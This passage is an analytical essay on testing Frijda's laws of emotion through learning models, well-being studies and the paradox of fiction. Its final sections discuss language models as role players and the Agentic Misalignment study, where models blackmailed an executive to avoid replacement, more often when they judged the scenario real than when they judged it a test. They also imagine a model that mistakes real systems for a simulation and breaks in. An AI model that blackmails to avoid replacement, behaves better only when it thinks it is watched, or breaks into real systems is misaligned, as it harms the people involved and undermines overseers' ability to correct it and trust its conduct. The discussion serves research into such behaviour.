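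Cravings are harder to classify. Frijda named addiction as one form that a long-lasting state of readiness can take. Frijda and colleagues describe the urges of someone giving up smoking or drinking as stinging and breath-cutting, so strong that they may feel like dying. A smoker who wants to stop may not value cigarettes at all. The craving could still be an emotion even if it serves no concern the smoker accepts, because people disown emotions too. A man who is ashamed of his jealousy and wishes he could get rid of it is still jealous. A craving belongs with hunger by Hume's distinction, since the cigarette matters to the smoker mainly because of the craving.

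Whether a compulsion involves an emotion depends on what drives it. Someone who goes back five times to check the stove may be afraid of a fire. In that case, the fear is an emotion and the checking is one of the actions it leads to. Another person may have no thought of fire and feel only that something is unfinished until they have checked, which is closer to an itch than to an emotion.

Urges and emotions often occur together, and Hume's treatment of pain helps to separate them. He classed pain as a sensation, not a passion, but noted that an attack of gout can cause a long series of passions, such as grief, hope and fear. Similarly, an itch can make someone fear they are ill, and a smoker may be ashamed of a craving. We can count the fear and the shame as emotions without deciding what to call the itch and the craving.

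Frijda would not have been entirely satisfied with this distinction. It groups lust with hunger rather than with emotion, which fits badly with his remark about the dragonflies and with a theory that began with falling in love. The distinction is best treated as a convention for separating different causes of interruption. It is easy to apply in the woman's case, because the judge can offer her lunch. If she eats and then works steadily until the evening, she was probably just hungry. If she keeps scrolling through her colleague's message while she eats, something other than hunger was interrupting her.

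## Checking how the response changes over time

Offering the woman lunch shows within an hour whether she was only hungry. Anger can last for months, and five of Frijda's laws describe how an emotion should change over that time, depending on whether the event lasts, recurs or compares badly with something else. A judge who records the woman's reactions can check them against these laws.

### What the five laws predict

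Suppose the committee upholds her complaint, and the department then puts her name on every report she writes. Or suppose the committee rejects it, and her colleague keeps leaving her name off.

| Law | If her name appears on every report | If he keeps leaving it off |
|---|---|---|
| Change | She is happy when she hears the decision and hardly thinks about it while nothing changes. | She is angriest when she learns that he will go on doing it. |
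| Habituation | The tenth credit pleases her less than the first. | The tenth omission hurts less than the first. |
| Comparative feeling | A footnote pleases her if she expected nothing and disappoints her if she expected the cover. | An omission hurts more if everyone else's name is there. |
| Hedonic asymmetry | Her pleasure eventually disappears. | Her hurt may last as long as the omissions do. |
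| Conservation of emotional momentum | A title page she has rarely looked at can still make her proud in ten years. | A message she has rarely reread can still make her furious in ten years. |

The laws of habituation and hedonic asymmetry seem to conflict over pain. *From (Frijda 1988)* states that continued hardships "lose their poignancy", yet pain "may persist under persisting adverse conditions". Both can be true if pain grows duller without disappearing. But the word "may" makes the law of asymmetry hard to refute with a single case, since the law holds whether the woman's hurt lasts or fades. Researchers can instead test whether pain generally outlasts a pleasure that was equally strong at the start.

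Under the law of change, emotions depend on a point of comparison, which can be something other than what a person is used to. Frijda warned that the law can therefore take "treacherous forms". The woman may be used to seeing her name in a footnote and still mind when a newcomer gets the cover.

If she stops reacting to the omissions, she may have got used to them, or she may be too tired or dejected to react to anything. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015), a review of how people tire of pleasures, describes how people who have had their fill of one food salivate again as soon as they get a new one, so they had not lost the capacity to respond. A judge could similarly try to distinguish the two possibilities by looking at how the woman reacts to a different kind of slight, such as a manager dropping her from a meeting. If she is indignant about the meeting, she has probably got used to the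 omissions in particular.

How a response changes also depends on what counts as the same event. Redden reports that people eating an identical assortment of jellybeans tired of them more slowly when the labels named the flavours, such as cherry or lemon, than when they said only "jellybean". In *Habituation to Complex Emotional Stimuli*, Averill, Malmstrom and colleagues (1972) showed people an accident scene from a film twenty times in each of three sessions, and showed them the whole film after each session. People's distress and skin conductance fell for the repeated scene and stayed lower when it came up in the film, but this carried over very little to similar accidents elsewhere in the film. So a woman who no longer minds being left off internal reports could be as upset as ever when she is left off a book.

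### How expectations make pleasure fade

A simple learning rule produces several of these effects. Let *r* stand for how good an outcome is, and *V* for how good the agent expects it to be. After each outcome, the agent corrects its expectation:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value of *V*. The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects at each update.

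Suppose each credit is worth 1 to the woman, she expects nothing at first, and α is 0.2. The first credit gives an error of 1, and her expectation rises to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8, and her expectation rises to 0.36. The third error is 0.64. Each error is four fifths of the one before, so the error at the *n*th credit is 0.8 to the power of *n* − 1, or about 0.11 at the eleventh. If her joy is proportional to the error, it has nearly gone by then, although a credit is still worth 1.

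This reproduces the law of habituation for pleasures. It also reproduces the law of change, because a steady condition that she fully expects produces no error, while any departure from it does. After the eleventh credit she expects 0.91, so if the credits then stop, the first omission gives an error of −0.91, even if an omission is worth zero to her. The rule also covers part of the law of comparative feeling. A footnote worth 0.5 gives an error of +0.5 if she expected nothing and −0.5 if she expected the cover, worth 1.

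Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, built a general theory of emotion on errors of this kind. The theory uses a fuller version of the error, which also takes account of what the agent can now expect from the future:

error = r + γV′ − V

Here *V*′ is the value of the situation the agent has just reached, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future outcomes count. When γ is 0, this reduces to the simple rule. Broekens proposes that joy is a positive error and distress a negative one, and that hope and fear are errors the agent computes while imagining what might happen. In his example, a six-year-old looks happily into a ravine while his mother, who has a firm hold of him, is terrified because she can imagine him falling and he can't. In this account, disappointment corrects an earlier hope, and relief corrects an earlier fear.

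Broekens and Baarslag (2014) argued in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* that the outcome itself can't be the joy, because it doesn't habituate as joy does. Broekens adds the case of two people who each end up with half a million. The one who had nothing before is delighted and the one who had a million is distressed, because their holdings changed in opposite directions.

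Broekens presents the theory as agreeing with Frijda's about the link between emotion and action, since an error changes how inclined the agent is to repeat what it did. But an error ends once the agent makes the correction, whereas Frijda's action readiness stays in control until the agent reaches its aim. The network that steers a dot through a maze may compute an error at every step without one process ever taking control from another. Broekens says that such programs simulate emotions and feel nothing. So a response that fades as the rule predicts fits Frijda's laws, but a judge still needs separate evidence of action readiness and control precedence.

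Solomon (1980) proposed another explanation of habituation, in which an emotional response sets off an opposite one that grows stronger with repetition and increasingly cancels the first. *Opponent-Process Theory & Motivation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a parachutist whose terror during the fall turns into relief and mild euphoria on landing. If joy is a prediction error, an experienced parachutist who fully expects to land safely should feel little on landing, but if Solomon is right, they should feel more than a beginner does.

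### What it takes to make pain last

The rule treats losses the same way as gains. If each omission is worth −1 to the woman, the errors are −1, −0.8, −0.64 and so on, reaching about −0.11 at the eleventh. Her distress fades as quickly as her joy would have, which contradicts the law of hedonic asymmetry. Broekens says his theory gives reward and punishment no special roles, so it has the same problem.

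Making losses count double does little to make her distress last. It starts at −2 but fades to about −0.21 by the eleventh omission. To last, it would have to fade more slowly or never fade completely.

The agent could learn more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones. With a learning rate of 0.05 for negative errors, each error is 95 per cent of the one before, and the error is still about −0.60 at the eleventh omission. Alternatively, the agent could keep the original learning rate, and its response could include a part that depends on the loss itself, expected or not. In the last column of the table, every omission adds a fixed −0.5 to the error.

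| Exposure | Gain, α = 0.2 | Loss, α = 0.2 | Loss, α = 0.05 | Loss, α = 0.2, with a fixed −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.95 | −1.30 |
| 3rd | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.90 | −1.14 |
| 11th | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| 44th | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.50 |

Learning slowly from bad surprises makes the agent misjudge the world. Suppose it repeatedly takes a fair gamble with a reward of 1 or −1. Its expectation should settle around zero, but if it learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises and 0.05 from bad ones, the expectation settles around 0.6. The agent would therefore give up something valuable to keep taking a worthless gamble. Broekens describes simulations of a related bias, in which agents that calculated their errors too optimistically took more risks and kept gambling. They also had more intense joy and less fear, which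 makes this bias a poor explanation for lasting pain.

Slow learning also only delays the end of the pain. The slow learner's error at the 44th omission is the same as the faster learner's at the 11th. If the law means that pain can last as long as its cause, only the fixed part gives the right result. The fixed part leaves the agent's expectations accurate, but including it means giving up the idea that emotion is only prediction error.

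The eleventh omission hurts about equally under both accounts, so the woman's expectations are a better test of which is right than the strength of her reaction. By then, the slow learner expects only −0.40, while the other agent expects −0.89. If she would bet heavily that her name will be missing again, has already told her family so, and is still hurt when she opens the report, surprise isn't the main cause of her hurt.

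A third possibility needs no change to the rule. Broekens suggests that rumination causes real distress because imagining a loss produces errors much as suffering one does. The woman may relive the theft every evening and compare it each time with how things were before. Her pain would then last because she keeps producing new errors, and it should ease on evenings when something else occupies her. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because an agent can never fully predict an outcome that keeps varying. A colleague who leaves her name off at random could upset her for longer than one who always does. But uncertainty would also prolong her joy if he credited her at random, so it can't explain why pain would outlast joy.

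### Why time alone does not help

Under the law of conservation of emotional momentum, repeated exposure can weaken an emotion, but time alone does not. The learning rule is consistent with this because it does not depend on elapsed time. Broekens explains that the agent updates a situation's value only when it visits that situation, so the value otherwise stays the same.

Suppose the woman has five unpleasant meetings with her colleague, each worth −1, with a learning rate of 0.2. The value she attaches to meeting him falls to −0.67. She then changes jobs and doesn't see him for ten years, and the value stays at −0.67 because only meetings change it. When she unexpectedly meets him at a conference, she passes from a neutral situation to one she values at −0.67. If γ is 0.9, the full version of the error gives about −0.60 before he speaks. If they then have ten uneventful meetings, each worth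 zero, the value recovers to about −0.07 and her distress at seeing him lessens.

A stored value is only a power to arouse emotion, so it doesn't mean that the woman was angry throughout those ten years.

The rule probably makes exposure look more thorough than it is, because it overwrites the old value. Broekens, drawing on research into fear, describes exposure as new learning in which people keep the frightening association but other outcomes become more prominent. After ten uneventful meetings, the woman's anger might therefore return more easily than a value of −0.07 suggests, for instance if she saw her colleague holding one of her reports.

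Pleasures cause a different difficulty, because they often recover after a rest. Under the rule, a song that someone has tired of should be just as dull after a month without it, since the expectation hasn't changed. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it, although people quickly tire of a food they eat repeatedly at one sitting. Pleasures don't always recover, though. In another study, people heard the chorus of their favourite song twenty times, and their enjoyment of it showed little sign of recovering three weeks later. Recovery doesn't contradict Frijda, whose law of habituation concerns pleasures that continue, but it shows that a single stored expectation is too simple a model of what people get used to.

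Redden also reports that people with amnesia tire less of what they eat, and that imagining eating something can make people tire of it. Enjoyment therefore depends partly on what people remember and imagine, not only on how often something has happened. The law also has exceptions. In one study, people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week came to like it more, although they had expected to like it less.

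### Small wins and losses in the laboratory

Researchers have tested the link between prediction errors and happiness with gambling games. In the best-known of these studies, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment.

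Rutledge and colleagues then looked for an equation that would predict these ratings. The one that worked best was:

Happiness = w₀ + w₁ΣγᵏCR + w₂ΣγᵏEV + w₃ΣγᵏRPE

CR is a guaranteed amount the person chose, EV is the average value of a gamble the person chose, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble's outcome appeared. The *w*s are weights the researchers fitted to each person's ratings. Each Σ sums over all the choices so far, and *k* is how many choices ago each one was. The forgetting factor γ makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so winning a pound five choices ago had about 8 per cent of the effect of winning one just now.

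The equation explained about 47 per cent of the variation in an average person's ratings. The participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, yet they were no happier at the end than at the start, as the law of change predicts. Comparison also mattered, since getting nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2 and happier if they could have lost £2. Neuroscience News' *New Equation Reveals How People’s Fortunes Affect Our Happiness* (2016) describes a later experiment in which a social partner's rewards also affected people's happiness, so the comparison need not be with one's own expectations.

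Expectations had two opposite effects. Choosing a promising gamble made people happier even when they never learned the outcome, but it also made a good outcome less surprising, and this second effect was larger. Rutledge and colleagues illustrate the result with an airline that warns passengers of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a delay of one hour. By their equation, the average passenger should be happier than if there had been no news.

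The finding has held up well. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the game on smartphones with 18,420 unpaid players and got the same pattern. FORRT's replication database entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, records a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) made the claim more precise, using a task in which people couldn't infer how likely a reward was from its size. Happiness followed the errors that helped people learn the task, which were about how likely a reward was, rather than errors about its size.

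These results support the laws of change and comparative feeling, at least for mild feelings about small sums. They are less informative about asymmetry. The equation uses one weight and one forgetting factor for both good and bad surprises, and it fits fairly well without allowing for lasting pain. But Frijda's law concerns adverse conditions that continue, and a loss of 36 pence is over in a moment. Evidence from outside gambling also conflicts with the theory that happiness is prediction error. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, studies of perception clearly link positive feelings to correct predictions, when the error is close to zero.

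Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why habituation and comparison would evolve. They simulated agents whose internal reward depended on the outcome, how it differed from what they expected, and how far it fell short of a standard. These agents were less happy, as measured by internal reward, than agents that responded only to the outcome, but they learned faster and did better in many environments. Comparison kept them exploring when they could have settled for a mediocre option. It became harmful when nothing limited it or when the environment offered too many similar options. The simulations give a plausible reason for two of Frijda's laws, but they can't show that human habituation evolved for that reason.

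Experiments with pictures come closer to testing asymmetry. Itkes (2017) reports that people's responses in feeling, heart rate and facial muscle activity all weakened as they saw the same pictures repeatedly, whether the pictures were pleasant or unpleasant. Satpute (2016) found a similar decline across pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures in a group of brain areas that includes several involved in emotion. Responses to unpleasant pictures therefore faded much as responses to pleasant ones did, but Frijda could fairly reply that a picture of a wound doesn't harm the viewer, and that seeing it for the twentieth time does no further damage to anything the viewer cares about.

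In Itkes's experiments, people's knowledge of whether a picture was pleasant or unpleasant did not weaken. A judge can easily confuse this knowledge with an emotional response. If someone asks the woman after a year whether the theft was outrageous, she will probably say yes, but her answer may express only what she knows.

### Years after good and bad fortune

The fairest test of the asymmetry law is to follow people whose circumstances have changed permanently. Broekens claims that people adapt to both good and bad changes, so that lottery winners are no happier a year later and victims of misfortune feel much better than they had predicted. The claim relies on a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the control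 group at 3.82, a difference too small to mean much. The paralysed people rated theirs at 2.96. They were less unhappy than many readers expected, but their lower rating is better evidence for asymmetry than for complete adaptation. The study also questioned people only after the event, so it couldn't show how anyone had changed.

Panel studies avoid that weakness by questioning the same people every year, both before and after an event such as becoming disabled. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) followed 951 people in German and British panels who became disabled. Their well-being fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little over the following years. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) found more recovery in British data, about 30 per cent of the initial fall for severe disability and 50 per cent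 for moderate disability.

In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied, and on average they didn't fully return to their earlier level even after finding work again. Because their dissatisfaction outlasted the unemployment that caused it, the finding goes beyond the asymmetry law and is closer to what the law of momentum describes.

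The effect of good fortune more often wears off. In an earlier study of the German panel, *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), Lucas and colleagues found that people became somewhat more satisfied around the time they married and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. People whose spouse died also recovered most of their earlier satisfaction, but this took years. Widowhood is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the asymmetry law, because the pain fades even though the loss is permanent. *The rationality of emotions across time* treats this as a philosophical puzzle, since the bereaved person has as much reason to grieve after a few months as on the first day.

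The clearest exception for pleasure comes from a Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), which surveyed lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time. The effect on how happy they felt was smaller.

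Most of these studies measured life satisfaction, a judgement that may behave more like the knowledge in Itkes's experiments than like a feeling. Lasting dissatisfaction doesn't prove that disabled or unemployed people are in an emotional state from day to day. It may also come from a series of new setbacks, such as a flight of stairs or another rejected application, each of which is a change for the worse. The evidence still supports a modest form of the law, that people often adapt less to serious and continuing harm than to comparable good fortune, although some pleasures last and many pains fade while their cause remains.

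### Reading a year of the woman's reactions

The asymmetry law should therefore carry less weight in the woman's case than the laws of change, habituation and comparison. If her anger fades over a year of omissions, the judge has no reason to doubt that she was angry at first. If it lasts, the asymmetry law could explain that, but so could a fresh insult every month or a habit of brooding.

The judge should record her reaction to each report as it comes out, because people are bad at predicting how they will adapt and may be no better at remembering how they did. She can note how long she stops working, whether she writes to the colleague and whether she tells anyone. She should also note what she expected, since an omission that shocks her in March can be one she fully expects by November.

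An irregular record can still be consistent with an emotion. Her reaction may jump when she hears that the colleague has won a prize with one of her reports, which the law of comparative feeling would explain. It may also grow with each omission, as frustration seems to do in a language model when a user keeps rejecting its answers. This fits Frijda's laws if each omission means something worse to her than the last, for example because the third convinces her that he will never stop.

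A pattern unrelated to events would be more suspicious. Suppose she is furious every Monday, whether or not a report has come out, and calm by Tuesday, whatever he has done. Or suppose nothing in her situation or thoughts has changed, but her fury switches on and off as abruptly as the moods of ACRES, the program from Frijda's group. The judge should then look for another cause, such as lack of sleep at weekends, before concluding that she is angry about the reports.

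## Checking whether the response depends on the event seeming real

The woman learned about the theft from a message. If a friend then tells her that the story is only office gossip, Frijda would expect her anger to weaken. His law of apparent reality says that events arouse emotion when people take them to be real, and that the emotion is stronger the more real they seem. To apply this law to her, a judge needs to know what Frijda meant by "real".

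### Seeing and knowing

An event can seem real in Frijda's sense even if the person doesn't believe it has happened. What people see or feel outweighs what they know, so an event can cause an emotion even when this conflicts with their considered judgement. In the 1988 article, Frijda wrote that telling someone with a phobia that spiders are harmless is useless once the person sees one crawling. He also noted that people get angry when someone steps on their toes, even if they know that nobody is to blame.

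In *Frijda's Laws of Emotion*, a popular summary, Murphy says that a photograph of a sad child can move people more than statistics about children in distress. Someone may fully believe the statistics and know that they describe far more suffering. Frijda used the law of apparent reality to explain why reason often has so little effect on passion. Reasoning tends to be about abstract or distant outcomes, whereas passions respond to what people see or vividly imagine.

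In the 2007 book, Frijda listed this law among those that later research had allowed him to make more precise. In the 1988 version he had mentioned only events, but he now wrote that emotions came from "events with meanings appraised as real". The difference matters when someone accepts a fact before grasping what it means. A widow may believe the hospital when it rings to say that her husband has died, but feel little until she finds herself laying the table for two.

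Almost any theory would predict that the woman's anger will fade if the friend proves the gossip false. Even someone who felt nothing about the theft would then stop writing a complaint about it. A better test of the law keeps her belief the same and changes only how real the theft seems. Suppose she has had no doubts since Wednesday, and on Friday the printed report arrives with her colleague's name on the cover. If her anger were only a prediction error, the cover should hardly affect her, because she fully expected it. Frijda's law predicts that she will be angrier when she sees it. The judge should compare her reaction to the cover with her reaction when someone merely mentions the theft, since any reminder could bring the anger back.

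The law would be empty if her anger were the only sign that the theft seemed real to her. Researchers who use virtual reality have a separate measure, presence, which is the sense of actually being in the simulated place. Diemer, Alpers and colleagues (2015) point out in *The impact of perception and presence on emotional reactions* that virtual reality relies on suitable perceptual cues to arouse emotion. According to *A predictive model for understanding the role of emotion*, Baños and colleagues found that people who felt more present in relaxing and joyful environments had stronger emotions.

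However, this correlation doesn't show which caused which. In research on spider fear, adding a spider to the virtual scene increased people's sense of presence, so emotion may also make a scene seem more real. A judge will therefore learn more from changing what the woman sees than from asking her how real the theft seems.

### Grief for people who never existed

People cry over novels and are frightened by films, although they know the events never happened. In "How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?" (1975), the philosopher Colin Radford imagined having a drink with a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister and then admits that he has no sister. The listener stops feeling sorry for her. Yet readers of Tolstoy pity Anna Karenina even though they know she doesn't exist.

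The puzzle became known as the paradox of fiction. It consists of three claims that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. People have genuine emotions about fictional characters and events.
2. People have genuine emotions only about things they believe to be real.
3. People don't believe that fictional characters and events are real.

Radford thought that readers really are moved, and that this makes them inconsistent. In "Fearing Fictions" (1978), Kendall Walton rejected the claim that they really are moved. In his example, Charles watches a horror film in which a green slime turns towards the camera. Charles shrieks and clutches his chair, and his heart pounds. But he doesn't believe he is in danger, and he has no inclination to leave the cinema or call the police. Walton called his state quasi-fear. In his view, Charles is playing a game of make-believe in which the slime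 threatens him, and his pounding heart makes it true in the game that he is afraid.

Other philosophers reject the second claim and argue that vividly imagining an event can be enough to cause an emotion. Frijda's law fits this answer best, because an event can seem real to someone who doesn't believe in it. A defender of the law then has to explain why the listener's pity for the sister disappears so quickly. Perhaps learning that the man has just lied to him gives the listener something more pressing to react to.

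Frijda replied to the objection about art in "Aesthetic emotions and reality" (1989). According to *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* (Beermann, Hosoya and colleagues, 2021), he held that emotions about films or plays can be as intense as everyday ones but differ because they refer to imagination. He wrote that "no one jumps up to warn Jane of the approaching snake" and that nobody tells Hamlet that Polonius is eavesdropping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* takes a similar example from Radford, who felt strongly about Mercutio's death in *Romeo and Juliet* but did not weep over the body or challenge Tybalt to a duel.

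Walton and Frijda both noticed that people don't act on their responses to fiction. Walton took this as a reason to deny that Charles, the moviegoer in his example, is afraid. Frijda's definition of emotion seems to support the same conclusion, but he treated art as a possible exception.

However, the lack of action is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone reading a biography of Anne Boleyn doesn't try to rescue her either, even though she was real, because she died centuries ago. We may likewise not act in response to fiction because there is nothing useful to do, rather than because the events seem unreal.

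### Presenting the same material as fact or fiction

Researchers can test the law by showing people identical material and telling only some of them that it is real. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* (Seppänen, Toivanen and colleagues, 2021) reviews several such experiments, with conflicting results. In an early study by Geen, videotaped fights aroused people more, as measured by blood pressure and skin conductance, when they were told the fights were real. Mocaiber and colleagues found that the brain's electrical response to emotional pictures was weaker when people took the pictures to be fictional. But in another study, film clips produced the same amount of sadness and anxiety whether people thought they were fiction or based on real events. People also felt hurt when a computer left them out of a ball-tossing game, even though they knew it was a computer.

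In a randomised trial, *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, people watched a filmed interview with a man who had done something seriously wrong. Those who thought it was real paid more attention than those who thought it was fictional, but both groups were about equally absorbed. Those who thought it was fictional were more willing to identify and sympathise with the man, though they didn't necessarily approve of what he did. Believing that an event is fictional can therefore change some parts of a response while leaving others much the same.

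Seppänen and colleagues compared real and fictional rudeness directed at the participants themselves. The 39 students, nearly all future teachers, sat for an interview and took part in theatre improvisation. In both situations, the other person sometimes belittled what the student said with a "yes, but", interrupted, or looked bored and avoided eye contact. The students knew that this behaviour was part of the improvisation exercises. In the interview, about half had no warning, and the rest knew that the interviewer would be impolite but not in what way.

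The researchers measured heart rate, skin conductance, activity in the muscles used to smile and frown, and a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain, which they took as a sign of wanting to withdraw. Averaged over the three kinds of rejection, the facial muscle and brain measures showed no difference between the interview and the improvisation. Heart rate was higher in the interview, but skin conductance responses were stronger in the improvisation, possibly because the exercises were new to the students and took more effort. Students with stronger heart, facial and brain responses in one situation also tended to have stronger ones in the other.

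The heart often slows for a few seconds after an unexpected rejection, so the researchers had predicted more slowing in the interview than in the improvisation. Yet when the other person said "yes, but", the students' hearts slowed sooner and more sharply in the improvisation, even though the students knew what was coming.

These results are suggestive but don't show that real and fictional rejection have the same effect. The rejections were mild, and average stress ratings never rose above 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 5. The interview and the improvisation also differed in ways unrelated to fiction, such as how enthusiastically the other person behaved. Comparing warned and unwarned students avoids this problem, because both groups had the same interview. The warning made no detectable difference, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

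### What fiction leaves out

The experiments suggest that presenting an event as fiction often does little to reduce feeling or bodily arousal. It seems to have a greater effect on what people are ready to do.

Beermann and colleagues asked 157 students in Berlin what 75 emotion terms convey about someone who has just had an aesthetic experience, such as watching a play or a sunset. Each student rated seven or eight of the terms on a long list of features, and the researchers then sorted the terms into 15 clusters. The most characteristic features of ten clusters included whether the person wanted the experience to continue or happen again. Only one cluster, which covered being intellectually stimulated, was characterised by whether the event mattered to the person's goals. Although these ratings concern the meanings of words, they suggest that people moved by a film are ready to do something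 about the film itself. They may want to keep watching, look away or see it again, which is real readiness in Frijda's sense, directed at something that exists. Their readiness towards the characters is at most the virtual kind that Frijda and Sundararajan attributed to refined emotions.

Knowing that a scene is unreal doesn't always prevent action. Seppänen and colleagues mention a virtual reality study in which people exposed to an extreme height behaved much as they would have at a real one, though they presumably knew they were in a laboratory. A film, by contrast, stays the same whatever the viewer does. Whether people act may therefore depend less on what they believe than on whether the scene surrounds them and responds to their movements.

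Fiction can also take control of attention, as when a reader misses a train stop, but its hold is usually easier to interrupt. Suppose the woman had read a novel about a stolen manuscript and been furious on behalf of the character who wrote it. If her manager had phoned, she would probably have taken the call and forgotten the thief until evening. Her anger at her real colleague, however, kept drawing her back to his message when she was trying to work. If she had lain awake composing letters to the fictional thief, the judge would have good evidence of control precedence even though the thief doesn't exist.

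The improvisation students came closer to this than most cinema audiences. Seppänen and colleagues report that participants in such exercises sometimes had to "shake off" unpleasant sensations after being rejected in a scene. A person playing a part may therefore still feel an emotion of their own, and we can ask whether the same is true of language models.

### Models that may be playing a part

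A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, including novels, film scripts and stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Developers then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. When the model writes that it is afraid, it may only be continuing the text as a frightened character would.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They illustrated it with a game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has usually settled on an object, but a model may not have. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggested that a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far,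 rather than committing to one at the start, and that this range narrows as the conversation continues.

This reading differs from the ordinary idea of acting. The improvisation students had concerns of their own, such as wanting people to listen to them, and being ignored in a scene could affect those concerns. Shanahan and colleagues did not assume that a model has a true self, with its own wishes, behind the characters it plays. If they are right, we can't draw conclusions about the model from the students, because there may be nobody behind the part for the events to upset.

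They did not conclude that role play is harmless. A model that plays a character with a survival instinct, and can send emails or move money, may do as much damage as a person really trying to survive.

Later work has questioned how much the role-play reading explains. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that the important questions are whether a model has internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They found good support for the representations but thought the evidence on dispositions was inconclusive. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) accepts that models learn to simulate many characters, but argues that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this character keeps the same preferences across thousands of conversations, calling it a character doesn't settle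 whether it has concerns in Frijda's sense. Someone judging this would have to look at what the assistant gives up and what it protects, as they would with anyone else.

The twenty-questions example is still a reason to be careful about single episodes. If a model reacts to bad news with anger in one run and with indifference when the same conversation is restarted, the anger may reflect which character happened to emerge more than any lasting concern.

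### When the model says it is in a test

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The researchers had models play an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In the replacement scenario, the assistant reads that an executive plans to replace it with another system that afternoon, and that the same executive is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use this information, but the researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to prevent the replacement. Many models from different companies blackmailed the executive in at least some runs.

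A model could easily suspect that such a convenient set of emails was staged. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". To find out how much it mattered, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before continuing. The model committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation.

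Frijda's law predicts such a difference if the prospect of replacement affects something like a concern, because a threat that seems unreal should produce less readiness to remove it. But a planner with no emotions would also have no reason to blackmail someone over a replacement that was never going to happen. The false gossip example has the same difficulty, since the woman would stop writing her complaint whether or not she had ever been angry.

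The model may also have behaved better because it expected researchers to read what it did. A shop assistant who returns a dropped wallet when she notices a camera still believes the wallet is real. The word "evaluation" suggests both that the situation is unreal and that someone is watching, so researchers would have to vary these two factors separately to tell the explanations apart.

Nor does the comparison show that the model's view of the situation affected its behaviour at all. The researchers did not assign some runs to seem real and others to seem staged. They sorted the runs by what the model wrote. Imagine 100 runs in which the model is already inclined to blackmail in 40 and not in the other 60, whatever it goes on to write about tests:

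| | Writes that it is real | Writes that it is a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to blackmail | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Not inclined to blackmail | 31 | 29 | 60 |
| Blackmail rate | 55.1% | 6.5% | 40% |

These invented numbers give exactly the rates that Lynch and colleagues found, but in this example changing what the model wrote would not change what it did. The same cautious reasoning might lead the model both to suspect a test and to leave the executive alone. Steering experiments in the same scenario give better evidence of causes, because researchers choose what to change inside the model.

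The result counts against the simplest version of the role-play reading. If the model were just continuing a thriller, recognising that the story was invented should not have made blackmail so rare, because novelists let their characters commit blackmail, and people in the filmed-interview trial were more indulgent towards a wrongdoer they thought was fictional. A defender of the reading could answer that the model changes roles once it has written that it is in an evaluation. It is then playing an AI system under examination, and such a character would probably behave well.

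A model's statements about whether an event is real may also not match what drives its behaviour, just as a person with a phobia can say a spider is harmless and still avoid it. A model might write that the emails are staged while the processes that select its next action respond to them much as they would to real ones. Perhaps this happened in some of the 6.5 per cent of runs, but we can't tell from the rates.

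A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as a simulation. Suppose researchers tell a model that it is attacking a simulated company in a security test, but accidentally connect it to the internet. The model finds signs that the systems are real, discounts them and breaks in.

In the blackmail scenario, harmful behaviour was rarer when the model wrote that it was in an evaluation, whereas in this imaginary security test, mistaking real systems for simulated ones leads to harm. Frijda's laws fit both cases. An agent should be less ready to defend itself when a threat seems unreal, and should have less reason to hold back when the consequences of its own actions seem unreal. But ordinary instruction-following would explain the break-in just as well, because breaking into systems was the task and would have done no damage in a simulation. A judge therefore can't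 use a rise or fall in harmful behaviour to tell whether an emotion is stronger or weaker.

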